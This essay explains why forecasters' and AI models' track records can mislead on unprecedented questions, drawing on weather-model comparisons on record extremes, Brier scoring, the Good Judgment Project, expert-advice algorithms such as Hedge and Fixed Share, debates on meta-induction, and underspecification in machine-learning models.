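# Why an advisor's track record is a poor guide in unprecedented situations

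## How a track record becomes a reason for trust

A track record is an advisor's scored answers to past questions with known outcomes. People and automated systems use track records to decide whom to believe when they cannot check an answer themselves. Investors compare fund managers, weather services compare models, and software that draws on several AI systems compares their test scores. The practice works well on questions that resemble the old ones but poorly on a new kind of question, for which no available advisor has a score.

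Suppose the hottest June day ever measured in a city reached 40°C, and the local weather office has two forecasts for the day after tomorrow. An AI model trained on about four decades of past weather predicts 39°C, while a model that solves the equations of atmospheric physics predicts 42°C. Over the past year, the AI model has had smaller errors. The duty officer must decide today whether to open cooling centres and call in hospital staff, and the decision depends on which model to believe about a day that may break the June record.

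The conflict in this invented city also occurs in real forecasting. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI weather models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all land points in 2020, most of the AI models had smaller temperature errors than HRES. Where heat, cold or wind broke the local record, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. In later studies, researchers dispute how general that reversal is. Explaining their reasons requires defining some terms first.

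An *advisor* here is any source of answers or forecasts: a person, a crowd, a statistical model or an AI system. To *defer* is to accept an advisor's answer without checking it oneself. A *regime* is a class of situations in which the information available to an advisor has the same relation to what turns out to be true. An officer who accepts the 39°C forecast on the basis of last year's errors is deferring because of a track record and assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the coming day belongs to the same regime as last year's days.

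### Scoring an advisor

The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. A lower score is better. Here are two imaginary advisors on three questions.

| Question | Outcome | Cautious advisor | Squared gap | Bold advisor | Squared gap |
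|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the minister resign by June? | 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Will the two states sign the treaty? | 0 | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Will oil pass $115 a barrel? | 0 | 60% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Brier score | | | 0.163 | | 0.277 |

The bold advisor came closer on two of the three questions but has the worse score, because squaring adds a large penalty for a confident miss. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is also better than the bold advisor's score. Advisors get their best expected score by reporting their beliefs honestly. If an advisor believes an event has probability p and states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p.

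Comparing forecasters' scores is of little use when they answered different questions, since some questions are very easy. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, contrasts the question of whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month with whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. Tournament researchers therefore compare forecasters on the same questions, or measure each score against the average score on that question.

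A single Brier score measures two abilities at once. An advisor has good *calibration* if about 70% of the events they put at 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability they state. The other ability, called *discrimination* or *resolution*, is telling likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. A forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and scores 0.21. A better forecaster sorts the days into two equal groups, says 10% for one and 50% for the other, and is right about both frequencies, which improves the score to 0.17. An exaggerator who sorts the days into the same groups but says 0% and 100% scores 0.30, which is worse than saying 30% every day.

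The arithmetic behind this is a standard decomposition, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, applied to political forecasters:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + variability

To measure miscalibration and resolution, we group the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. Variability depends only on how common the event is (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the rainy town). The exaggerator has the same resolution as the better forecaster, 0.04, but is penalized 0.13 for miscalibration. A listener who knows how the exaggerator distorts probabilities can correct the forecasts by reading 0% as 10% and 100% as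 50%, but needs past outcomes to learn this.

### What people do with the scores

The simplest way to use track records is to follow the advisor with the best one. A more cautious listener weights every advisor by past score, so that a good record gives an advisor more influence but not complete control. The best-known method of this kind is the Hedge rule, which multiplies an advisor's weight by a factor below one for each unit of loss. A listener can also send each type of question to the advisor who does best on that type.

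Typhoon forecasters might try that kind of sorting. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicts storm tracks better than physics-based models overall, but does worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023. Forecasters can't simply use the physics-based models for storms that will turn suddenly, because whether a storm will turn is what they are trying to find out. A sorting rule has to rely on something they can see beforehand, such as whether any of the models predicts a turn.

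### How far a good record lasted

The strongest case for respecting track records comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Tetlock had earlier gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts in their own subjects and found that they struggled to outperform even simple statistical models, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues recount in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). The experts' credentials were therefore a poor guide to their accuracy. The project won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran among five university teams from 2011 to 2015.

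After the first year, the project took the five best forecasters from each of its twelve experimental conditions, 60 people or about the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five elite teams. The group did not sink back toward the average as lucky winners do, though some outside experts had expected it to. Mellers and colleagues give second-year scores by stage for questions open at least a month. The tournament's scale ran from 0 to 2 because it added up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", so I have halved the scores to fit the definition used here. Superforecasters scored about 0.13 in a question's first week and 0.04 in its last, while ordinary teams with the same training in probability scored 0.20 and 0.08.

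The elite teams make that comparison harder to interpret, because superforecasters now had better colleagues and a flattering title. They were also more enthusiastic, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) provides a cleaner test because its analysis excludes the elite teams. It compares the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, chosen after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered about 15 each. The best group stayed more than half a standard deviation ahead of the worst for the rest of the two years. Some of that gap must come from training and teamwork, which the project had assigned at random, but a lasting difference is useful to someone choosing an advisor whatever its cause.

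AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the year-to-year correlation in accuracy across all forecasters was 0.65. Although some individuals slipped, the group's advantage seems to have lasted well beyond the tournament. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared them with users of a public forecasting site on 108 questions from the following six years, matching forecasts made on the same question and the same day. The superforecasters scored 0.083 and the site's users 0.130, with the scores again halved. The company that sells superforecasters' services published this white paper, so it deserves some caution, though its result agrees in direction with the academic results.

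IARPA chose the questions these forecasters answered, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt by the end of November 2011, and who would win Taiwan's presidential election. Questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, with a range of 2 to 418 days. Within this set of questions, people who did better on one region, answer format or question length tended to do better on the others, and Mellers and colleagues found that a single underlying factor captured much of the variation.

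There is much less evidence that forecasters can stay accurate over longer periods. In Tetlock's earlier study, expert accuracy fell toward chance at about five years. AI Impacts, which reviewed the Good Judgment Project for lessons on forecasting AI, warned that the project's findings may not extend to technological change or longer horizons. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the full method for finding top forecasters as recruiting thousands of people, asking them 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and selecting the top 2%. It notes that this method does not suit tournaments whose questions take many years to resolve.

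### Three things "unprecedented" can mean

A forecaster's record can still be a reason for trust when something happens for the first time. Nobody had seen the 2012 Russian succession before, yet good forecasters in the tournament were still good at questions like it. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) points out that many important risks are unique, and that some thinkers doubt one can put probabilities on them at all. Others reply that every event is unique under some description.

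A surprising outcome is not enough to discredit a track record either. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began near 20%, the usual rate for a period of that length, and drifted lower. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, and the trained teams ended up with a worse score than untrained people working alone. It was a bad miss, but the question was of a familiar kind. Events with a 20% chance do happen, and one of them is little evidence against a record built on a hundred questions. A record stops being a good guide only when something separates the new question from the scored ones, which can happen in three quite different ways.

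**Unfamiliar inputs, familiar mechanism.** The 42°C day is an example. Air obeys the same physics at 42°C as at 38°C, but the AI model's training data contains no June day that hot from this city. Meteorologists call a physically possible event that is missing from the historical record a gray swan, and *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies the term to AI weather models. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, as if their predictions had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data.

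Part of that pattern may come from the scoring. Grading forecasts only on days that turned out extreme favors any advisor that predicts extremes too often, because its false alarms fall on days that aren't graded. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also tested cases where the forecast itself exceeded the old record, and HRES still did better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found that the ranking depends heavily on the measure. HRES tended to do better on observed extremes, while AI models generally did better on measures that also count false alarms. Most of the difference came from miscalibration, with the AI models predicting too few records and HRES raising more false alarms. Like the exaggerator's habit, this may be correctable, but the study estimated the correction from the outcomes of the same year it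 was testing, which a duty officer would not yet know.

The type of model matters too. The AI models in the original comparison were each trained to give a single best guess, which pulls forecasts toward the average of the possible futures. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four AI systems that produce a range of outcomes with the European Centre's physics-based equivalent. The AI systems did better on record-breaking heat and cold at almost every lead time, but their advantage on wind shrank as the records got more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about heat, but acknowledges that such models may still have limits beyond their training data.

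So a track record from ordinary days can still hold for unfamiliar inputs, depending on the advisor and the variable. Researchers were able to find this out by collecting scores from record-breaking days, which are unprecedented where they occur but common across the planet. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting neighbouring grid points separately.

A track record can mislead when the mechanism behind the outcomes changes, even though the inputs may look ordinary. For example, an analyst might have a fine record of predicting interest rates from a central bank's statements, earned while the bank was defending a fixed exchange rate. If a new government drops the exchange-rate target and tells the bank to control inflation, the statements may keep their old phrasing, but the same phrases now precede different decisions. Neither the analyst nor anyone deferring to the analyst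 can tell from the wording that the regime has ended. A longer record from the old regime would only make the listener more confident in predictions that are no longer reliable.

Some questions never produce a score, or produce one too late to help. The tournament had a few of the first kind, in a sense. One pair of questions was whether North Korea would detonate another nuclear device if a United Nations committee added names to its sanctions list, and whether it would if the committee did not. Only one of those conditions could come true, so the forecast for the other could never be scored. Claims about what a rejected policy would have done can't be scored for the same reason. Other questions will be resolved only decades from now, or only by the disaster the forecast was supposed to help avoid. In such cases the mechanism may be familiar, but there is no timely feedback to show who understands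 it.

### Where all three uses run short

Suppose the weather office has 1,000 past forecasts of whether the temperature would cross a danger line. On 990 of those days no model predicted a record, and the AI model has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.08 against 0.10 for the physics-based model. On the other ten days at least one model predicted a record, and the AI model scores 0.40 against 0.20. Over all 1,000 days, the AI model still scores better, 0.083 against 0.101. An officer who always uses the model with the best overall score will therefore use the AI model even on the days when its score is twice as bad. An officer who weights the models by overall score will also favor the AI model on those days, but less strongly. Using whichever model does best on each type of day gives the right answer, provided the office has recorded the ten days separately and is willing to trust so small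 a sample.

Without the ten days, the office is in the position of anyone facing a kind of question that no advisor has met. The best scorer is still the best on the 990 ordinary days, and the weights still come from those days. The sorting rule has no entry for the new type, and the office cannot get one from the record. Following, weighting and sorting all need scores from the regime the question belongs to, and a longer record from another regime does not supply them.

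## Weighting advisors by past errors, and what the guarantee covers

The weather office could weight its two models by their past errors and adjust the weights after every forecast. Computer scientists have studied such rules since about 1990 under the name *prediction with expert advice*. They have proved that over a long run of questions, a listener who adjusts the weights in the right way does almost as well as the best advisor, without knowing at the start which advisor that will be. The proof does not assume that the future resembles the past, so the theorem seems relevant to unprecedented questions.

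### The game and the Hedge rule

A listener has N advisors and plays T rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The listener divides weight among the advisors, in shares that add up to 1.
2. The advisors answer. The listener either averages their answers using the shares, or picks one advisor at random with the shares as probabilities.
3. The outcome becomes known, and each advisor suffers a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible).
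4. The listener suffers a loss too, and then changes the shares.

If a listener picks one advisor at random, with probabilities equal to the advisors' shares, the expected loss is the average of the advisors' losses weighted by those shares. Averaging the advisors' forecasts is at least as good when the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, as in the Brier score. Suppose two equally weighted advisors give probabilities of 90% and 50% to an event that then happens. Their losses are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while the loss for their combined forecast of 70% is 0.09.

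The outcomes can follow any pattern, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the listener's rule and wants it to fail. No rule can guarantee a low total loss then, because every advisor might do badly. The theory therefore measures *regret*, the listener's total loss minus the total loss of the best single advisor in hindsight.

Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, notes that copying whichever advisor has the lowest total loss so far often works well but can go very wrong when the lead keeps changing. Suppose advisor A loses 0.5 in the first round and B loses nothing, and from then on the current leader always loses 1 while the other advisor loses 0. The lead then changes every round, and a listener who copies the leader is wrong each time, although each advisor is wrong only about half the time.

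Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, moves more gradually. Every advisor starts with a weight of 1, and after each round the listener updates each weight:

w_i ← w_i · exp(−η · loss_i)

An advisor's share is its weight divided by the total. The learning rate, η (eta), sets the size of the penalty. With η = 0.1, a complete miss multiplies an advisor's weight by 0.905 and half a miss by 0.951. After many rounds the weight is exp(−η × total loss), so a miss three years ago counts as much as one yesterday.

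Researchers still use the rule as a standard component. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026), for example, uses it to analyse trade between a buyer and a seller.

### Where the guarantee comes from

Textbooks such as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) and *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) prove the guarantee by tracking the total weight of all the advisors, which starts at N. If the listener has a bad round, advisors with large shares of the weight must have done badly too, so the total shrinks. A round in which the listener loses h multiplies the total by at most exp(−ηh + η²/8). After T rounds in which the listener loses L overall, the total weight is therefore at most N · exp(−ηL + η²T/8).

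The total also cannot be smaller than the weight of the best advisor. If that advisor's total loss is L*, its weight is exp(−ηL*), and so

exp(−ηL*) ≤ N · exp(−ηL + η²T/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the cost of learning slowly, and the second is the cost of overreacting to single rounds. Their sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives the usual form of the guarantee:

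regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this bound to Freund and Schapire. It also appears in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the standard textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. Choosing the best η requires knowing T in advance. A listener who doesn't know T can lower η over time. For that case, *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N), which is about 41% larger than the first bound.

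Here is what the guarantee amounts to with ten advisors.

| Rounds | Largest possible loss | Regret bound | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 33.9 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.7 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The guarantee is strong over 1,000 rounds. A listener who starts with no idea which of the ten advisors to trust loses at most 34 more than the best one, whatever happens. Over five rounds, the bound is almost half the largest possible loss. For a single round, it is 1.07, which is more than the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

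A better proof could not tighten the guarantee much. In the first round all ten advisors have equal shares, so if one is right and nine are wrong, the listener loses 0.9 while the best advisor loses nothing. Sterkenburg also reports that, for losses in general, no rule can make regret grow more slowly than the order of √(T ln N). For squared error, though, a related rule keeps total regret below a constant however long the game lasts. With ten advisors that constant is (ln 10)/2, or about 1.15, which is again more than one forecast can lose.

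### A regime change that the guarantee allows

A listener who meets a new kind of question usually has old scores and unequal weights. Those weights can make the first round worse.

Suppose advisors A and B answer 1,000 questions. A loses 0.1 on each and B loses 0.2, for totals of 100 and 200. The recommended η for two advisors and 1,000 rounds is about 0.0745. By the end, A's weight is about 1,700 times B's, or 99.94% of the total weight. Hedge has lost about 109, which is about 9 more than A.

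Then the regime changes without any visible sign. For the next 100 questions, A is always wrong and B is always right. Hedge loses 0.999 on the first of them. A still has 98% of the weight after being wrong 50 times in a row, and 68% after 90 times. The two advisors' weights become equal only after the hundredth question, when each has lost 200 in total. Hedge loses about 91 over those 100 questions.

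The guarantee holds throughout. Over all 1,100 rounds, A and B have each lost 200 and Hedge has lost about 200. Hedge's regret is roughly 0.3, far below the limit of about 20 for a game of this length, so it has done extremely well by the theory's measure.

Regret is a poor measure here because it compares the listener with the best single advisor over the whole game, and the regime change left no single advisor who did well throughout. It also adds up losses from both regimes, so a listener can do well for 1,000 rounds, fail in nearly all of the next 100, and still match the benchmark. Adding up losses this way makes sense only if the listener can recover from a bad round, so it doesn't work when errors are permanent.

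A longer record makes the delay worse. In the old regime A gained 0.1 on B with each question, so one complete failure cancels the advantage from ten questions. If the old regime had lasted 5,000 questions, A's lead would have been 500, and after 100 straight failures A would still have had nearly all the weight.

### Tracking a change of leader

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth took up this problem in the 1990s. According to *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (Asi, Raman and Saha, 2025), they pointed out that ordinary regret is only meaningful in a stationary environment. They proposed a harder benchmark, which *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes. To compute it, one splits the rounds into segments, chooses an advisor for each segment, and adds up the chosen advisors' losses. In the example, the best choice with one switch is A for 1,000 rounds and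 then B, for a total loss of 100. Against that benchmark, Hedge has a regret of about 100.

Herbster and Warmuth's rule, Fixed Share, adds one step to Hedge. After the usual update, every advisor gives up a fraction α of its share, and the listener divides the proceeds equally:

share_i ← α/N + (1 − α) · share_i

No advisor's share can now fall below α/N, so an advisor with a bad record can regain share quickly. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) explains that the guarantee is best when α equals the actual rate at which one advisor replaces another as the best. One change in 1,100 rounds suggests an α of about 0.001. The next table uses this value in the example and leaves η unchanged.

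| | Old regime (1,000 rounds) | New regime (100 rounds) | Total loss | First round of new regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor A | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1 |
| Advisor B | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Hedge | 109 | 91 | 200 | 0.999 |
| Fixed Share, α = 0.001 | 114 | 37 | 151 | 0.94 |
| Equal shares throughout | 150 | 50 | 200 | 0.50 |
| A, then B (chosen in hindsight) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Fixed Share's total loss in the old regime is about 5 higher than Hedge's, because it keeps about 6% of the weight on B. But B has most of the weight after about 35 rounds of the new regime, compared with 100 under Hedge. The extra loss is worth accepting for anyone who will face many questions after a change.

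One way to see why Fixed Share works is to treat every possible sequence of advisors, such as "A for 1,000 rounds, then B", as a single advisor and run Hedge on all of them. With two advisors and 1,100 rounds, there are about 10³³¹ sequences, far too many to track. *Adaptive time series forecasting with markovian variance switching* (2024) notes that Fixed Share gives the same result as running Hedge on the sequences with starting weights that make switches rare, but stores only one weight per advisor.

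The guarantee is that regret against the best sequence of advisors with S switches grows like √(TS ln N), and Asi and colleagues report that no rule can improve on that order. Other versions make use of conditions that recur. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) covers cases in which the best advisor keeps coming from the same small group, so an advisor who did well in an earlier recession can regain weight quickly in the next one.

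On the first question of a new regime, though, Fixed Share loses 0.94. It does slightly better than Hedge there only because the listener decided beforehand to keep some weight on B. The record contained no evidence that B would be good at the new questions. The listener could raise α for more protection. At α = 1, every advisor gets an equal share in every round, which cuts the loss on the first new question to 0.50 but raises the loss in the old regime to 150, because the weights no longer depend on the record.

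Asi and colleagues also discuss *adaptive regret*, which measures the listener's regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds. The guarantee is useful for a long stretch after a change, but for a single round the bound is again larger than the largest possible loss.

### Advisors for some questions only

When the listener can see that a question is unusual, another remedy is to give weight to some advisors only in the conditions where they are good. Researchers call such advisors *sleeping experts*, or specialists.

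*Online Aggregation of Unbounded Losses Using Shifting Experts with Confidence* (V'yugin and Trunov, 2018) applies the idea to forecasting electricity consumption an hour ahead. An advisor might specialize in a season, a temperature range, working days or public holidays. In each round, the listener averages the forecasts of only the advisors who are awake. Sleeping advisors are assigned the same loss as the listener, so silence neither helps nor hurts them. The listener's regret against a specialist therefore counts only the rounds when that specialist was awake.

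V'yugin and Trunov also allow confidence levels between 0 and 1, because competence often fades gradually. A specialist in warm weather, for example, becomes less reliable as the temperature drops. In their tests, the version with graded confidence forecast better than the one in which advisors were either fully awake or asleep.

Specialists also allow a separate guarantee for each group of questions. The listener makes a copy of every advisor for every group, and each copy is awake only for questions in its group. If the groups don't overlap, this is the same as running Hedge separately in each. If they do overlap, as "record heat" and "coastal city" might, one set of specialists can still cover them all, and the extra error the guarantee allows grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies.

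The weather office could do this with two groups, ordinary days and days when some model predicts a record. The AI model's excellent scores on ordinary days would no longer raise its weight in the second group. But in the earlier example the office had only ten record days, and for two advisors and ten rounds the regret bound is √(10 × ln 2 / 2), or about 1.9. The two models' Brier scores on those days were 0.40 and 0.20, a total difference of 2.0 over ten days. The guarantee therefore allows the office to do almost as badly as if it had used the worse model every time. After 100 such days the bound would be 5.9 and the difference 20, so the guarantee would limit the office's extra loss to less than a third of the difference.

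Someone also has to define the groups and recognize which one a question belongs to. That is possible for a forecast above the old record but much harder for the analyst reading a central bank's statements. When a group has no past questions, its specialists still have the weights the listener gave them at the start. Programs that route questions among AI models have the same difficulty with a new type of task.

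Nor is the difficulty peculiar to weighting rules. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, considers learners whose questions may come from parts of the world they have hardly seen. A number σ between 0 and 1 limits how unfamiliar the questions can be. At σ = 1 they all come from one fixed distribution, and near 0 an adversary can choose them almost freely. Blanchard proves that, for some families of possible rules, any learning method can be forced to make at least this many mistakes on average:

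min( (1/12) · √(dT(1 − σ)/σ), T/24 )

Here d measures how rich the family of rules is. With d = 10 and 1,000 questions, the minimum is about 8 mistakes at σ = 0.5 and about 42 at σ = 0.01. These minimums hold even if one unchanging rule answers every question correctly and the data contain no noise, so unfamiliar inputs alone are enough to cause the extra mistakes.

The rules above also assume that the listener sees every advisor's loss in every round. In *Learning to Use Learners' Advice*, Singla, Hassani and Krause (2017) study a listener who consults one advisor at a time, where only the advisor consulted gets feedback and improves. The advisor who would be best after some practice may start badly, be consulted less often and never get that practice. They prove that, without some coordination between the listener and the advisors, no selection rule can guarantee that average regret shrinks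 to zero. They solve this by letting the listener withhold some of the feedback that advisors would otherwise receive. The same problem could easily arise in a new regime, since even a very adaptable advisor may do badly at first.

### Is following past success the best anyone can do?

Philosophers have applied the same mathematics to the problem of justifying induction, the practice of projecting past patterns into the future. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we cannot justify induction by pointing out that it has worked so far, because that argument is itself an induction. Someone who always expects the opposite of past patterns could argue just as well that their method has failed so far and will therefore succeed.

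In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach tried to prove the weaker claim that induction will succeed if any method can. But a clairvoyant might predict perfectly in a world with no patterns for induction to find.

Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, defends a repaired version that he has developed over many years. He applies induction to methods instead of events, and calls this *meta-induction*. A meta-inductivist gives more weight to a clairvoyant who has a good record. Schurz's preferred rule is essentially Hedge with a learning rate that falls over time. He uses the regret bound to argue that this rule is optimal in the long run among all *accessible* methods, those whose predictions and past scores the listener can see. This holds in every possible world, but it does not make meta-induction reliable. In some worlds the optimal method is only "the best of a bad lot",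 because every accessible method fails.

The second part of the argument is empirical. Scientific methods have had the best record so far, so meta-induction currently supports following them. Sterkenburg thinks the whole argument comes remarkably close to justifying induction, but with qualifications. One is that it can only justify following the scientific method for now. If another method later built up a better record, the same argument would support following that method instead.

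The main objection comes from the "no free lunch" theorems of the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert. Suppose A has answered three yes-or-no questions correctly, B has got all three wrong, and they disagree about the fourth. Two possible worlds fit the record so far. In one of them A is right about the fourth question, and in the other B is. If we count both worlds equally, the record gives us no reason to prefer A, and the same would be true after 3,000 questions. In general, when we average over all possible worlds, every method makes the same number of errors on questions it has not yet seen. (This version applies to answers that are simply right or wrong. Under the Brier score, the same average favors whoever stays closest to 50%, again regardless of the record.)

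Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, compares choosing the method that did best on held-out past data with choosing the one that did worst. He shows that under some ways of assigning probabilities to worlds, choosing the worst does better than guessing at random, while choosing the best does worse than guessing.

Wolpert accepts the regret theorems and says they concern head-to-head comparisons. Hedge never falls far behind any of its advisors over the whole game, while an advisor can fall very far behind Hedge. Wolpert argues that this difference gives us no reason to prefer Hedge under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory, where a rule's value depends on how well it does on average over the worlds we consider likely.

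Schurz replies that counting all worlds equally is itself a strong assumption. It makes learning from experience impossible, and over an infinite sequence it gives zero probability to all the worlds in which meta-induction outperforms inferior methods. Wolpert says his theorem assumes no particular probabilities and also holds if we average over all the ways of assigning them. Schurz answers that this average repeats the equal count, applying it to ways of assigning probabilities instead of to worlds. The optimality theorem covers only accessible methods, whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. If those include the predictions of someone who picks the worst method, and they do well, they will gain weight like any others.

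I find Schurz convincing on the first point, since nobody has to treat all possible worlds as equally likely. But I think Wolpert is right that we still can't choose a method until we say which worlds are more likely, and we can't get that from the regret bound. Schurz also concedes that his defense is harder in the short run, where meta-induction does have some regret. He considers a small regret worth accepting because meta-induction does well when there are patterns to find and avoids very large losses when there are none.

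### A single new question

That is a reasonable argument for a policy that someone will use many times, but a very weak one for using it on a single question of a new kind.

Under Schurz's bound, the average score of meta-induction after n rounds with m methods is at most 1.77 × √(ln m / n) below that of the best method. With ten methods, the bound is 2.7 after one round and does not fall below 1 until the eighth. After 1,000 rounds it is only 0.085, but it applies to the average over all 1,000 rounds. One more round can change that average by no more than about 0.001, so the listener could be completely wrong about the new question and the theorem would still be true.

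So when a question is new, a good reason to follow the advisor with the best record has to be a reason to think the old regime still holds. The duty officer has something like this for the physics-based model, because the evidence that its equations still hold at 42°C goes far beyond one office's forecasting scores. We have no such reason to follow the analyst whose record comes from the fixed exchange rate once the bank has a new target.

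Schurz says that if we know what sort of environment we are in and which method works best there, we should use that method from the start. If we only have good reason to believe this, he recommends adding the method to the pool and continuing to apply meta-induction to the pool, in case we are wrong. This is sensible advice for a long series of questions, but on the first question a newly added method has no score, so its influence depends on the starting weight we choose.

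Sometimes we can find a more relevant record by changing which forecasts we count. Other central banks have changed their targets before, and a few analysts will have made forecasts in the months after those changes. We could group those forecasts and score the analysts on them separately. With enough cases, the guarantee for that group would start to be useful, even though this bank has never changed its target. If nobody has made forecasts after a comparable change, the group is empty, and the first forecast uses whatever weights we chose at the start.

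## How equally good records can hide different advice

A listener can have plenty of relevant scores and still be unable to choose between two advisors. Their records can differ only if they answered past questions differently. Two advisors who always gave the same answers have the same record, even if they would disagree completely about the next question.

Suppose two epidemiologists are forecasting a new disease in its first weeks. Both use the standard model, in which an infected person passes the disease to β people a day and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost nobody is immune, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. The first epidemiologist believes β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, and the second believes β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. Both pairs give a growth rate of 0.2, so their early forecasts match and earn the same scores. But the first epidemiologist expects about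 30% of the population to have the disease at the peak, and the second expects less than 5%.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses an epidemic model to introduce a problem that also affects AI systems. In the paper's simulation, versions of the model that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Someone planning hospital beds couldn't work out which version to trust from a few more early scores, but a measurement of how long patients stay infectious would settle it.

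### Models that differ only in a random seed

A training method is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on test questions from the same source as the training data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other questions.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines things like a network's starting weights. The researchers scored the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on heavily distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

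| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

On ordinary photographs, the copies' scores were nearly the same. On pixelated ones, their scores were spread more than 20 times as widely, and a copy one standard deviation above the average scored almost 5 points higher than a copy one below it. On ObjectNet the scores stayed close together, but two copies typically gave different answers to 51% of the photographs, compared with 16% on ImageNet. Part of that increase comes from the larger number of mistakes, since two copies can both be wrong about a photograph and still give different answers.

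Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped much. The correlation between ordinary scores and scores on distorted photographs was too weak to distinguish from zero, although with 50 copies the researchers could have missed a modest one. Another experiment had a larger sample of 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from people's genes. The models did about equally well on British participants, and their rankings on British and non-British participants had a correlation of only 0.135.

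When a method is underspecified, some of the models it produces may be good on the new questions, but the ordinary scores don't show which ones. This differs from the more familiar case in which every model learns the same misleading cue. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Retraining it with another seed would probably not remove the fault, because the ink did predict the diagnosis in the training data.

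The pattern also appears in language and speech. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the early language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. On sentences that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

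Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the random seed. The copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on other audiobook recordings, but by as much as 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The copy that did best on the audiobooks did worst of the six on Common Voice.

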